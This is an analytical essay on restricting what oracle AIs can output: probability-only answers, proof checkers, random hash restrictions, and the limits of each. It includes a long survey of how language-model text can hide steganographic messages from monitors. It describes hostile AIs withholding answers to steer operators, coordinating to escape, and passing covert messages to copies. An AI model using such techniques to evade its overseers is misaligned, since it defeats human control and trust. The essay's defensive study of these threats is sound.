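In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues propose an oracle called Scientist AI. The user supplies a question and a possible answer, and the system estimates the probability that the answer is correct. One component develops theories that explain the available data, and another uses those theories to calculate the probability.

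If the system rounds each probability to a whole percentage, each one has 101 possible values and can carry up to 6.7 bits, compared with about 20 bits at six decimal places. The total grows when users compare options. To find the best of 32 drugs, a user would ask for 32 probabilities, which can carry up to 213 bits even when rounded to whole percentages, whereas naming one drug takes 5 bits.

The case for the design therefore rests less on the number of bits than on the system's lack of choice. Each question has one correct probability, given the data and the starting assumptions, so a system that always reports it has no freedom to steer its users. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* acknowledges that a real system will only approximate this number. This leaves some room for choice. If users can't detect errors of up to 5 percentage points, the system can choose among 11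 whole percentages, which is about 3.5 bits per answer.

Coarser rounding removes most of that freedom but makes small risks indistinguishable from zero. Even when answers are rounded to whole percentages, a danger of 1 in 250 and one of 1 in a million both appear as 0%. For safety questions, operators would do better to keep the 101 values but space them unevenly, with many more near zero.

People act on probabilities too, so the system's training matters as much as its output format. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes training a system only on a fixed set of data and never rewarding or selecting it for what happens after people use its answers. The low-bandwidth oracle, by contrast, receives its reward after people have acted, so it can gain from a self-fulfilling answer.

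They also prove a limit on the chance that training accidentally produces a dangerous system. That chance is at most

C × R,

where R is the largest share of dangerous systems among those with a similar training error, and C is the most that training can multiply this share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million. The limit has the same form as the number of answers multiplied by the baseline risk, and the same weakness, since somebody has to estimate the two factors. Bengio and colleagues argue that both are small, partly because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. That is plausible for a takeover, but less so for a single wrong answer about a bridge, and they exclude harm from honest mistakes. They also leave open whether the guarantee would hold if several such systems interacted.

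Self-fulfilling predictions remain possible. Suppose a bank's customers will stay calm if the system publishes a 5% chance that the bank will fail, and the chance will then be 5%. If the system publishes 90%, they will withdraw their money and the chance will become 90%. Either prediction would be accurate. In the proposed design, separate code chooses between them, using rules that people have written and checked, such as preferring the prediction that leads to less harm. This seems better than leaving the choice to the trained system, though it gives whoever writes the rules some influence over the bank.

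If the system estimates that releasing a probability would raise the risk of harm too much, the surrounding code outputs "noprediction" instead. This adds only one possible output, but a user who knows the rule learns from it that the estimated risk was too high.

Along with a probability, the system may give the statements it relied on, such as a sketch of a proof. These statements would help users check its reasoning, but they can carry far more information than the probability. If operators allow only the probability, a mathematician can learn that a theorem is 97% likely to be true but doesn't get a machine-checkable proof.

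## When a long answer is needed: passing only a checker's verdict, or restricting the choice at random

A mathematician who hears that a theorem is 97% likely to be true still doesn't know whether it is. An oracle could give her a proof, but a proof can run to hundreds of pages, which leaves plenty of room for a hidden message. The operators can instead have a simple program check the proof and tell her only whether it is correct. If people need the long answer itself, they can accept it only when it falls in a small, randomly chosen subset of the possible answers, which leaves an untrusted system few answers to choose from.

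### A proof that nobody reads

In a formal proof, every line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by one of a few fixed rules. Finding a proof may take years, but a short program can check it line by line. Yudkowsky builds on this difference in *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*. He imagines a conversation in which Alice wants an AI that only answers questions and Bob keeps finding ways for it to do harm. Alice seals the AI in a chamber on the Moon, runs it inside three layers of simulation, and limits its answers to a few bits. Bob still objects because even a few bits of advice could steer people towards a hostile AI later.

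Alice then gives up on advice. People choose a theorem in advance, and the AI writes a proof in Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory, a system of axioms from which nearly all ordinary mathematics can be derived. The proof goes to a verifier that outputs a single 1 or 0, and thermite then destroys the verifier. Bob agrees that this might work.

The proof has to be discarded because even a correct proof can carry a hidden message. If it contains 20 lemmas that don't depend on each other, the writer can put them in about 2.4 × 10^18 different orders, so the order alone can encode 61 bits. The choice of variable names can encode more. In an earlier post, *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano warned that a valid proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem, might also encode a threat.

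A verdict from a checker is safer than an ordinary yes or no, although both carry at most 1 bit. Suppose engineers state as a theorem that no beam in their computer model of a bridge exceeds its rated stress under the heaviest permitted load. A yes-or-no oracle that wanted a collapse would say yes to every flawed design. An oracle that has to supply a proof can't do this, because a false theorem has no correct proof. It can only stay silent about a sound design, which makes the engineers waste some time on a redesign. Silence can still do harm, so this works only if the engineers treat it as a reason for caution.

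### Questions whose answers a computer can check quickly

Simon Fischer's post *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?* extends the idea from theorems to all problems in the class NP. These are yes-or-no questions where an ordinary computer can quickly confirm a "yes" if it is given the right evidence, called a certificate. For example, an inspector might ask whether a van can visit 50 bridges in under 900 kilometres. The certificate is a route, and the checker only has to add up the distances.

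Fischer's list of uses includes designing software and hardware to a specification, finding security holes in programs and breaking ciphers. Users could use the last two against other people, even if the channel protects the users themselves from the oracle.

An inspector who learns only that a short route exists still has to find it. Christiano proposed extracting the full answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, each put to a fresh AI. The operators first ask whether there is a proof of length 1, then of length 2, and so on until the checker confirms one. They then ask whether there is a proof of that length beginning with 0, and if not, with 1, and continue one digit at a time. If the AIs answer honestly, the series ends with the shortest proof they could find and, among those of equal length, the first in numerical order, so none of the AIs picks the proof.

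An AI that withholds a valid answer even once can steer the search to a dangerous one. Suppose a problem has two valid answers, 010 and 101, and the second is dangerous. The operators first ask for an answer beginning with 0. An honest AI would show 010 to the checker and end the search, but a hostile AI can say nothing. The operators then conclude that no answer begins with 0 and move on to those beginning with 1. Even if every later AI is truthful, the search will end at 101.

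To prevent this, Christiano proposed destroying any AI that failed to satisfy the checker and rewarding any that succeeded. He assumed that each AI would care about this more than about anything that happened later. Commenters replied that the AIs might coordinate without communicating, with some accepting destruction so that a later one could escape. Christiano withdrew the proposal in a note added to the post, writing that the scheme "doesn't work at all".

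Fischer's remedy is to require proof of a "no" as well. A checker that can send follow-up questions and make private random choices can confirm a surprising number of negative claims, even though showing that no good route exists, for example, seems to require checking every route.

Suppose the AI claims that two networks of pipes are different, meaning that no renaming of the junctions would turn one into the other. The checker secretly picks one of the networks, shuffles the names of its junctions, and asks the AI which network it came from. If the networks differ, a capable AI can always tell which one was picked. If they are the same, it can only guess, and it has less than one chance in a million of guessing right 20 times in a row.

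Complexity theorists have proved that exchanges like this, called interactive proofs, can settle any yes-or-no problem that a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it took. In the search above, the hostile AI would now have to prove that no valid answer begins with 0. It can't, because 010 is valid, so the operators would see that the AI had failed to cooperate instead of receiving a false "no". Fischer says it is unclear how much extra work the exchange would require from the AI. If the work is enormous, a careful laboratory might be unable to use the method or might fall behind a careless one.

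*Gatekeeper variation* avoids the long search by accepting only problems with at most one valid answer. A program first checks a formal proof that the problem qualifies, then checks the AI's answer and releases it after exactly one hour. Finding the prime factors of a large number, smallest first, is one such problem. The factors of a 600-digit number take up about 2,000 bits, but the AI can choose only whether to supply them, so it controls 1 bit.

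This seems the neatest of these designs where it applies. But one reply to the post objected that the problems that most need a general AI tend to be ambiguous. For example, there are many sound ways to build a bridge.

### Why silence does not mean "false"

When no valid proof arrives, the theorem may be false, the AI may have failed to find a proof, or it may have found one and withheld it. A theorem can also be true without having any proof in the chosen system. Aaronson's *The 8000th Busy Beaver number eludes ZF set theory* gives the example of a program that lists every consequence of the usual axioms of mathematics and stops if it finds a contradiction. If the axioms are consistent, the program runs forever, but by Gödel's incompleteness theorem the axioms can't prove this. An AI asked whether the program runs forever therefore couldn't supply a valid proof, however honest and capable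 it was.

*A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory*, by Yedidia and Aaronson, explicitly describes such a machine with 7,910 internal states. It presumably runs forever, but the standard axioms, if consistent, cannot prove that it does. Such cases are unusual, so an engineer who gets no answer about a bridge has more reason to suspect a hard problem or an uncooperative AI than a question the axioms cannot settle.

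Withholding is the more serious problem. Suppose engineers ask for safety proofs for two reactor designs, and both proofs exist, but the AI proves the theorem for only one. The engineers build that design, which has a fault that the theorem doesn't cover. The AI chose the reactor by withholding the other proof, even though every verdict from the checker was correct.

Fischer calls strategic silence a potentially fatal obstacle to his approach and suggests two partial defences. Operators can give the same questions to several different AIs and stop using any that seems to hold back, though this requires some idea of how hard the questions are. They can also decide before they start which question will follow each possible result. That stops them from improvising under the AI's influence, but the AI can still choose among the planned branches. Operators also may not be able to plan a whole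 research programme in advance.

A commenter on Fischer's later work wondered whether an AI could conquer the world with "one awkwardly delivered kilobyte or less". A kilobyte holds as much information as about 8,000 yes-or-no verdicts, so a laboratory that asks a few dozen questions is much safer than one that connects the checker to an automatic stream of questions.

### Flaws in the checker

The argument assumes that the checker accepts only correct proofs. If a bug lets it accept a proof of even one false statement that the operators might ask about, the AI can say yes when it should have been forced to stay silent. For that statement, the design is no better than an ordinary yes-or-no oracle, and probably worse, because people will trust its answer completely.

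A worse bug would let a specially written proof take over the computer that is checking it. The AI could then send anything that computer can send. The one-bit memory cell described earlier would still limit the output to one bit, though it wouldn't ensure that the bit was true.

In *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI*, Sarma and Hay (2017) worry about mathematical software more generally. They point out that flaws in a mathematical tool may do little harm while people use it on its own, but a larger AI system could exploit them to manipulate its users. Computer algebra systems, which solve equations and work out integrals, are a concern because they developed largely separately from the programs that check proofs. Sarma and Hay want researchers to connect the two so that the software can justify its results, which would be useful whether or not anyone builds a dangerous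 oracle.

Replies to *Gatekeeper variation* pointed out that even a perfect checker does not block covert channels that bypass it, such as the temperature of the AI's processor. In another post, *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, Christiano suggested running the AI in encrypted form, using a technique that lets a computer process data without decrypting it.

### Few theorems settle a practical question

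Bob's last objection in Yudkowsky's conversation is that the system is now useless. Alice suggests asking it whether the Riemann hypothesis has a proof, and Bob asks how that would save the world. He says researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky works on AI safety, almost never know exactly which theorem they want to prove. If people had always had such an oracle, he says, some areas of mathematics would be decades ahead, but he estimates that the institute's own field would be only a week or a month ahead, because most of its work is thinking up the theorems.

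Alice then proposes that the AI suggest theorems too. Bob refuses because a system that both designs the framework and proves things about it has a wide channel again and could hide a trap in the framework.

"Useless" seems too strong, since Bob sets the standard at saving the world. A proof that a program contains no error of a certain kind would be valuable to anyone who runs a power station. But somebody first has to write down exactly what the program should do, and the mistakes are often in that description. The bridge proof covers only the computer model, so it doesn't rule out a cracked beam or a load that nobody thought of.

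Fischer would like to use such an oracle for a "pivotal act", a single achievement that stops everyone else from building a dangerous AI. His most ambitious suggestion is to write a mathematical specification for molecular machines and ask the oracle for designs that meet it. He doesn't know whether anyone could write such a specification.

People also want proofs for what they can learn from them. Suppose a laboratory has an AI write 700 proofs and publishes them in full. One verdict per proof would take 700 bits, while the full texts would come to 7 million bits, even at 10,000 characters per proof and one bit per character. The full texts would be far more useful to mathematicians, because a new method of proof may matter more to them than the theorem. But a correct proof could still carry other information in its wording, so the safety argument for the provability oracle does not apply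 to these texts.

### Accepting one answer in ten million

Getting a proof one digit at a time takes about two questions per digit. Christiano also sketched a much faster version, in which about 80 questions would be enough for a proof of length one trillion. The operators use about half of the questions to find the proof's length. They use the rest to find how many random conditions, each excluding half of all possible proofs, they can add before only one or two valid proofs remain. The last AI then gives them a whole proof, but it has almost no choice about which one.

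In *How to safely use an optimizer*, Fischer (2024) makes this kind of random restriction the main safeguard and does without the search. His method is for satisficing answers, which meet a stated standard but don't have to be the best. A program must be able to test the standard. S is the set of all satisficing answers, and |S| is the number of them. Some of these answers may be dangerous because they also serve the AI's own purpose, and D is the set of those answers. Fischer argues that an answer has to be very carefully chosen to serve a hidden purpose, so D should be a tiny part of S.

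The operators pick a number m and a random hash function h, which assigns every possible answer a number from 0 to m − 1. They accept an answer only if it meets the standard and its number is 0. On average, one answer in m passes the random test. The AI has to know h to search for an answer that passes, but knowing h doesn't help it if no dangerous answer passes.

The rule must come from a family that is "strongly universal". This means that for any two different answers x and y, and any two numbers a and b from 0 to m − 1,

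P(h(x) = a and h(y) = b) = 1/m².

So each answer has a 1/m chance of getting the number 0, and the numbers of any two different answers are independent. Operators could get the same property by rolling an m-sided die for every possible answer, but that would take 2^1000 rolls for 1,000-bit answers. A strongly universal rule needs only a number of random bits proportional to the length of the answer, and the AI must have no influence over those bits.

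Fischer's first claim is that a dangerous answer is unlikely to pass if m is much larger than |D|. The chance that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. Each dangerous answer passes with probability 1/m, and there are |D| of them, so

P(at least one dangerous answer passes) ≤ |D| / m.

His second claim is that about |S| / m satisficing answers will pass if this number is large. Let X be the number that pass. Its average is |S| / m, because each of the |S| answers has a chance of 1/m. Each answer adds (1/m)(1 − 1/m) to the variance of X, which measures how far X tends to be from its average. The variances simply add up, because any two answers are independent, so the variance of X is less than |S| / m. Chebyshev's inequality says that the chance of being at least t away from the average is at most the variance divided by t². Therefore

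P(X differs from |S|/m by at least t) < (|S| / m) / t².

For no satisficing answer to pass, X would have to differ from its average by the whole of |S| / m. Putting this in place of t gives

P(no satisficing answer passes) < m / |S|.

Suppose a task has 10^12 satisficing answers, of which 1,000 are dangerous, and the operators set m to 10^7. The chance that any dangerous answer passes is at most 1,000 / 10^7, or 1 in 10,000. On average, 100,000 satisficing answers pass. The chance that the actual number differs from this by 5% or more is below 0.4%, and the chance that none passes is below 1 in 100,000. The AI's task is harder, since only about one in ten million satisficing answers is still acceptable, but the operators can receive a complete answer of any length.

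The same calculation for other values of m shows the trade-off.

| m | Satisficing answers that pass, on average | Chance that a dangerous one passes |
|---|---|---|
| 10^11 | 10 | At most 1 in 100 million |
| 10^9 | 1,000 | At most 1 in 1 million |
| 10^7 | 100,000 | At most 1 in 10,000 |
| 10^5 | 10 million | At most 1 in 100 |
| 10^3 | 1 billion | No protection |

In every row, the risk is at most the average number of answers that pass multiplied by the dangerous share of S, which is one in a billion. This is the same limit as for a fixed list, except that the list is chosen at random. If m is as large as |S|, about one answer passes, and the AI in effect draws a satisficing answer at random. Fischer notes that this approximates a "quantilizer", a proposed kind of AI that picks at random from the best few per cent of its options instead of taking the best one.

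### Counting answers and choosing m

The proofs are sound, but the operators still have to estimate |S| and |D|. Fischer admits that he doesn't know how to choose m in practice. He suggests estimating |S| from easier problems with known solutions. He is otherwise optimistic, because he thinks a plan to take over the world is so hard to devise that |D| must be many orders of magnitude smaller than |S|.

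The estimates are harder to make than they sound because the rule counts every different string of characters as a separate answer. Suppose the answer is a computer program and the AI can rename its variables in 10 million ways without changing what it does. One dangerous program counts as 10 million dangerous answers. With m at 10^7, there is about a 63% chance that at least one version passes, if the versions pass independently.

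If safe programs have just as many versions as dangerous ones, the dangerous share hasn't changed and the operators can raise m to match. But a long program can vary in more places than a short one, so if the dangerous programs tend to be long, their share could be much larger than expected. An assessor should probably insist that every program follow one standard form, with fixed names and no comments, which would remove most of this difference.

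### Lowering m when no answer comes

Suppose the operators set m to 10^7 and the AI returns nothing. They may reasonably conclude that the task was too hard and try again with 10^6, then 10^5, and so on, weakening the protection each time. An honest AI will answer as soon as it can, but a hostile one can wait until the restriction is loose enough for a dangerous answer to pass. At 10^3, one of the 1,000 dangerous answers will pass on average, and at 100 about ten will.

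Fischer warns about this and suggests comparing several AIs or modifying those that perform suspiciously badly. He thinks this defence could fail because all AIs above a certain level of ability might work out the same strategy of keeping quiet. A commenter on his post proposed starting with a huge m and slowly reducing it, so that the AI would have only a couple of bits of choice in the first answer to appear. Fischer replied that this too is dangerous if the AI is withholding answers, and the commenter said that people should then give up on using it.

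The proposal becomes reasonable if the operators fix the lowest m before they start and stop when they reach it. Suppose they begin at 10^11 and divide by ten each time, down to 10^7, with a new random rule for every attempt. The risks for the five attempts add up to at most about 1 in 9,000, hardly more than the risk of the last attempt alone. If they then give up, a hostile AI has gained very little by waiting. This holds only if they don't return to the question later with a lower limit, which may be hard if the answer is worth billions.

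As with a fixed list, the risks of separate questions add up, so 100 questions at 1 in 10,000 each may carry a total risk of 1%.

A lower m may be acceptable if the AI is not all-powerful. Fischer points out that a few dangerous answers may then pass the random test without the AI being able to find them. This assumes that raising m makes it at least as hard to find a dangerous answer as a safe one. Nobody has shown this, and a test on one model would be weak evidence about a more capable one.

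### What one bit could do to a database

Gwern, a writer on technology and AI, criticized the method in a comment on Fischer's post. Gwern imagined an AI that has only one bit of influence left and is asked for a plan to cure cancer. The plan needs a database, and the AI can choose between two respectable products, MongoDB and PostgreSQL. By Gwern's account, MongoDB came with default passwords that careless users failed to change. The AI picks MongoDB every time, gives honest reasons, and waits for somebody to break in and copy the AI.

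Another person replied, and Fischer agreed, that this AI has more than one bit of influence. When two answers pass the random test, the AI can choose between two complete plans selected at random, but it can't write a plan and then set the detail that matters most. If both plans use PostgreSQL, the AI can't choose a different database.

If a share q of all satisficing plans has a given flaw, the chance that at least one of two random plans has it is 1 − (1 − q)². The table compares this with the other possibilities.

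| Share of plans with the flaw | Risk with one random plan | Risk when a hostile AI chooses between two random plans | Risk when it controls the detail itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 0.0001% | 0.0002% | 100% |
| 1% | 1% | 1.99% | 100% |
| 50% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
| 90% | 90% | 99% | 100% |

When the flaw is rare, the reply is clearly right. If 1% of plans have the flaw, the AI would need about 460 random plans, or nearly 9 bits of choice, to be 99% sure of finding one that has it. But Gwern had described both databases as common choices. If half of all plans use MongoDB, the AI needs only seven random plans, or less than 3 bits of choice, for the same certainty. Fischer remarked that measuring influence in bits is subtler than it looks.

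Gwern's point also still holds after the correction. If unsafe plans are common, a single bit can add a lot to the risk in absolute terms. In the table it adds 25 percentage points when half the plans have the flaw, which is the most that a choice between two random plans can add. Restricting the choice to two plans prevents the AI from raising the risk to 100%, but the operators still have a 75% chance of getting a plan that exposes the system.

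The AI can also gain by refusing to answer. Suppose 1% of plans have the flaw, and the operators draw a new random rule whenever they get no answer. The AI can refuse until a flawed plan passes the test. Within 100 draws, it has an 87% chance of getting such an opportunity, so the limit on redraws matters as much as the number of plans.

In Gwern's story, the operators are reassured when they ask dozens of times and find MongoDB in every plan. Under Fischer's method, this result should alarm them if they know that about half of all good plans use something else. If the AI had to choose between two random plans on each attempt, even a hostile AI could choose MongoDB only about three times in four, and the chance of 24 MongoDB plans in a row would be about 1 in 1,000. The operators could therefore use repeated draws to detect an AI that has gotten around the restriction.

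### Harm from what a plan leaves out

Gwern's broader objection applies even if the AI isn't hostile. In the first version of the story, the AI produces an honest plan for curing cancer, and people study it in detail and find nothing suspicious. But the plan never tells them to change the default passwords. Within hours strangers have copied the AI, and soon thousands of people are using it without its safety training. The AI could have predicted this, but nobody had asked it about security. Gwern argues that there are far more ways to be insecure than secure, so plans normally fail in this way. If so, D is not a tiny part of S, and drawing a plan at random offers little protection.

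Fischer replied that removing deliberate sabotage is still extremely useful. The operators would then be defending against ordinary hackers and accidents, not an opponent smarter than they are. He would also keep the computer that runs the AI off the internet and carry out the plan on different machines. Gwern answered that people might once have expected to keep language models offline too, yet they connected them to the internet. Fischer conceded that his method does nothing about this. He describes it as a last resort and would prefer that nobody build an untrustworthy oracle.

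Both of them seem right about different dangers. Random restriction works against answers that are harmful only because somebody selected them. It doesn't help with a flaw that most answers share, which operators can address only by changing the standard. For example, if they require every database to have a unique password and have a program test for it, plans without one drop out of S before the random draw. This works only for flaws the operators know about. Another commenter compared the problem of unknown flaws to giving James Watt, the steam engine pioneer, a nuclear power plant that works exactly as he asked, without telling him about radioactivity.

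Unsafe answers are also common when the goal is ambitious. In a later comment, Fischer accepted that his assumption holds only if the goal is not too ambitious, and gave the example of asking a paperclip factory's AI for 10^30 paperclips. Almost any plan that achieves this would be a disaster, whoever picked it. Another reader doubted that dangerous answers could be rare for any pivotal act, since most pivotal acts involve technology that could easily take over the world. The method therefore looks most promising for tasks like designing an alloy or writing software with a limited job, where people would be fairly comfortable using an answer drawn at random.

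## How much a longer text can hide

People will usually just read an AI system's explanation rather than put it through a proof checker or a random draw, and a text that reads well can still carry a message to somebody else. Suppose an engineer asks why an alloy failed, and the answer can call the rust "serious", "severe", "heavy" or "extensive". If all four words suit her equally well, the choice makes no difference to her, but a receiver who knows the code learns which of four things is true. If the four words are equally likely, the choice carries 2 bits. Ten such choices carry 20 bits, so the system could give her any of about a million paragraphs that all mean the same to her.

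Whole sentences can be interchangeable too. Roger and Greenblatt (2023), in *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, trained GPT-3.5 to begin its answers with one of 18 bland sentences. Each sentence stood for a US election year, which the model had to work out from the user's biography to guess the user's politics. The choice of sentence carries about 4.2 bits. The model's answers matched the user's views 80% of the time when it used these openings, compared with 54% when it answered directly. The model was both sender and receiver, since it could read its own opening sentence before giving an opinion.

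The hidden capacity of a text is the most bits it can reliably carry to a receiver without an observer noticing, so it depends on the observer. The engineer would hardly notice the word "extensive" in one paragraph, but a program that counts words across thousands of answers might detect it.

### Keeping words at their usual frequencies

Synonyms are rarely equally common. Suppose ordinary answers use the four words at the rates in the middle column below, but a sender uses all four equally often.

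| Word | Ordinary answers | Answers with a hidden message |
|---|---|---|
| Serious | 50% | 25% |
| Severe | 25% | 25% |
| Heavy | 12.5% | 25% |
| Extensive | 12.5% | 25% |

The sender transmits 2 bits per choice, but its word frequencies differ from those of ordinary text. An observer who initially considers a hidden message as likely as not can correctly judge whether there is one 62.5% of the time after seeing a single word. Counting how often "serious" appears in 100 such choices raises the accuracy above 99%.

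A sender that wants to stay unnoticed has to use each word at its usual rate, and this reduces what it can send. Its limit is then the entropy of the choice,

H = −Σ p log2 p,

where p is the usual probability of each word. Here H is 1.75 bits. If one word has a 95% chance and the only alternative has 5%, H is less than 0.3 bits, so predictable passages hide very little.

Roger and Greenblatt measured this kind of unpredictability in answers by Llama 2, an open model from Meta. Its answers to a mixed set of instructions were about 1,274 characters long and had about 783 bits of entropy, or 0.6 bits per character. For maths questions, the figures were 807 characters and 521 bits. These totals include the model's choices about what to say, so wording alone can hide fewer bits. Other models will differ, but 0.6 bits per character is a reasonable estimate for a typical chatbot answer.

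### Texts that no statistical test can tell apart

The strictest test of a hidden message asks whether texts that contain one follow exactly the same distribution as texts that don't. The cryptographer Christian Cachin proposed it in 1998. Write C(x) for the probability that an ordinary text is x, and S(x) for the probability that a text with a hidden message is x. The difference between the two distributions is

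D = Σx C(x) log2 [C(x) / S(x)].

*Computing Low-Entropy Couplings for Large-Support Distributions* (2024) restates Cachin's condition that a scheme is perfectly secure if D is zero, which happens only when the distributions are identical. Wang and Moulin point out in *Perfectly Secure Steganography* that no statistical test can then reliably detect the message. In the table above, D is 0.25 bits for each choice.

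A perfectly secure scheme can hide more than a tiny message. Wang and Moulin found that the few existing perfectly secure schemes had rates that shrank towards zero, and proved that much better ones were possible. Their proof assumes that each symbol of the ordinary text is independent of the others, which is far from true of prose. *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* (2008) weakened this assumption by allowing each symbol to depend on a fixed number of earlier ones. As the texts get longer, the number of bits its scheme hides approaches the full entropy of the ordinary text. For the Llama 2 answers, the corresponding ceiling would be 783 bits each, enough for three encryption keys. The paper also shows that some assumption about the ordinary texts is unavoidable.

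Nobody knows the exact distribution of human prose, but a language model calculates a probability for every possible next word, so a sender can match the distribution of its ordinary output. *Minimum-Entropy Coupling Approximation Guarantees Beyond the Majorization Barrier* (2023) describes a method by Schroeder de Witt and colleagues that uses this. They proved that a scheme is perfectly secure if and only if it corresponds to a "coupling", which pairs messages with texts while leaving the probabilities of both unchanged. The coupling with the lowest entropy conveys the most information. Suppose the message is one random bit, and a writer normally chooses between two words with probabilities of 70% and 30%. The best coupling then conveys about 0.4 bits through that word, although the word's entropy is 0.88 bits. The team tested their method on text from GPT-2 and audio from another model.

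Working schemes have fallen short of the ceiling. According to *Provable Secure Steganography Based on Adaptive Dynamic Sampling* (2025), finding the best coupling is computationally very hard, and the approximations lose some capacity. Another method's long-run rate depends only on the probability of the most likely word, so in the rust example it would be at most 1 bit instead of 1.75. *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (2026) reports that the practical version of the coupling method makes some errors and becomes slow with a large vocabulary. An assessor would still be wise to assume the full entropy, since later schemes may solve these engineering problems.

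### What the sender and receiver must share

In Cachin's setting, the sender and receiver first agree on a secret key over a secure channel. The sender uses the key to encrypt the message, so that its bits look random and don't disturb the usual word frequencies. Without the key, an observer can't read the message or tell that it is there.

Perfect secrecy of this kind generally needs a key as long as the message. A short key is enough under a weaker test, which requires only that no observer with realistic computing power can do noticeably better than guessing. An observer with unlimited power could try all 2^256 values of a 256-bit key and see which one produced a sensible message, but no real computer could finish the search. *Undetectable Steganography for Language Models* (Zamir, 2024) describes a scheme of this weaker type that hides a message in a language model's answer without affecting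 the quality of the text. An observer without the key cannot feasibly tell such answers from the model's normal ones. For an assessor, the two tests are nearly equivalent because every real monitor has limited computing power.

*Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages* (2026) cites a 2026 theoretical paper by Vaikuntanathan and Zamir on how AI agents that share no key in advance could still hold undetectable conversations. The need for a key may therefore not protect an oracle, even if its operators reset it after every question.

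These schemes also need control over which word comes next. In an ordinary chatbot, the model supplies the probabilities and a separate program draws the word at random. If the operators run that program honestly, a model can't use the draw to send anything. It could still choose a word by making it almost certain, but that changes the probabilities that a perfectly secure scheme has to preserve. The published results therefore probably apply more to what a person or company could do with a model than to what a boxed model could do alone.

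### Hiding a text in another of the same length

In *LLMs can hide text in other text of the same length*, Norelli and Bronstein (2025) hid a passage attacking Julius Caesar in a recipe for roast boar, and again in a speech praising him. Each cover text had as many tokens (the words and word fragments that a model processes) as the hidden passage. A receiver with the secret key can recover every word of the passage. An open model with 8 billion parameters, small by current standards, did this on a laptop in seconds.

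This does not break the entropy limit, because the hidden text is predictable. An answer of 1,274 characters with 783 bits of entropy can in principle hold another answer of the same kind, which also needs about 783 bits, but not 1,274 random characters, which would need several thousand. When Norelli and Bronstein tried to hide a random string of 32 digits and letters in a recipe, the recipe came out as gibberish. The string contained only 128 bits, which about 210 characters of ordinary prose could hold at 0.6 bits per character. But their method has to fit each piece of the hidden text into one token of the disguise, and can't spread a surprising piece over several.

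The method has other requirements:

- The receiver needs exactly the same model, and must run it under the same conditions. Even different graphics chips can cause errors.
- Both sides need a secret prompt, which also sets the topic and tone of the disguise.
- The receiver needs the exact text, so a changed word will probably spoil what follows.

To test how plausible the disguises were, the researchers cut 1,000 Reddit posts to 85 tokens each and used a language model to calculate the probability of each post. They then hid three of the posts in 100 disguises each. The probabilities of all the disguises fell within the range for the real posts, but on average a disguise was less probable than the post it hid. The same difference appeared with a second model. A disguise sometimes can't use the most probable next word, such as "Caesar" after "Gaius Julius", which a good model gives a probability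 of over 95%.

Norelli and Bronstein's scheme wouldn't pass Cachin's test, and they don't claim that it would. They think formal models of steganography rest on unrealistic assumptions, and they show only that the texts look meaningful. That is enough to fool a human reader, but a monitor that compared many answers with the model's usual probabilities would have a better chance of detecting the hidden text.

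Finding the message itself would be much harder. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a secret prompt of only three tokens has 10^15 possible values. An attacker who tried prompts that make sense might need fewer guesses, but nobody knows how many fewer. A wrong prompt can also produce a different, equally believable message, so a sender pressured to reveal the prompt could give a false one.

The result means that the length of an oracle's answer is, on its own, a poor guide to its safety. Operators who would refuse to release a dangerous page should also hesitate to release any page of the same length to a receiver who might have the same model and prompt.

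### Measuring what a text does for different readers

Cachin's test needs a distribution of ordinary texts, which the assessor may not have for an untrusted AI system. The assessor could collect the system's earlier answers, but would first have to know that those contained no hidden messages. In *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) avoid the problem by looking at what readers do with a text. In Simmons's prisoners' problem, the prisoners exchange messages because they want to escape, so a successful message should eventually change what they do.

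Their method compares two readers. One is the suspected receiver. The other, which they call the sentinel, is a trusted system of similar ability that doesn't know the code. The assessor picks a task, scores both readers without the text, and then scores them again with it. If U is the best average score that a reader can achieve, the text's usable information for that reader is

I = U(with the text) − U(without the text),

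and the "steganographic gap" is

Δ = I(receiver) − I(sentinel).

Suppose a bridge oracle writes a paragraph about each design, and another copy of the model works for the contractor. An assessor suspects that the copy learns from these paragraphs whether the engineers have begun to distrust the oracle. To test this, the assessor collects cases where the answer is known and asks both readers to guess it.

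| Reader | Correct without the paragraph | Correct with the paragraph | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy at the contractor | 50% | 90% | 40 points |
| Trusted sentinel | 50% | 60% | 10 points |

The gap is 30 percentage points. Dividing it by the receiver's gain gives a normalised gap of 0.75, so three quarters of the paragraph's usefulness for this task is available only to the copy. If the paragraphs openly said that the engineers were suspicious, both readers would score 90% and the gap would be zero.

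The gap measures how useful the hidden information is, not how many bits it contains. If the truth is equally likely to be yes or no, a score of 90% shows that the paragraph conveys at least 0.53 bits about it, but sets no upper limit on what else the paragraph hides. A single decisive bit can produce a larger gap than a thousand irrelevant bits, which produce none. Measuring usefulness suits the problem of a strategic sender, because a sender with only one bit would use it for the most damaging fact.

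Anwar and colleagues show that Cachin's test is a special case. If the task is to say whether a text contains a hidden message, and the receiver always knows, the normalised gap is 1 for a perfectly secure scheme and 0 for one that anyone can detect with certainty. In the rust example, where an observer of one word is right 62.5% of the time, the gap would be 0.75.

They also checked that the measure works on codes they had planted. They trained one model to track coin flips using two code words for heads and two for tails. The normalised gap was 0.92 when the sentinel had learnt none of the code and 0.29 when it had learnt one word for each side. Giving a sentinel more time to reason about the text also narrowed the gap, because it worked out the code more often.

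In another test, a model learnt to summarise loan applications in a friendly or an unfriendly tone depending on the applicant's nationality. The tone predicted the loan decision, but an untrained model could read it just as well, so there was no positive gap and, by this measure, no hidden message. A busy loan officer might still miss the tone. Anwar and colleagues suggest using people as the sentinel when the aim is to keep texts understandable to people.

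### When a gap of zero is misleading

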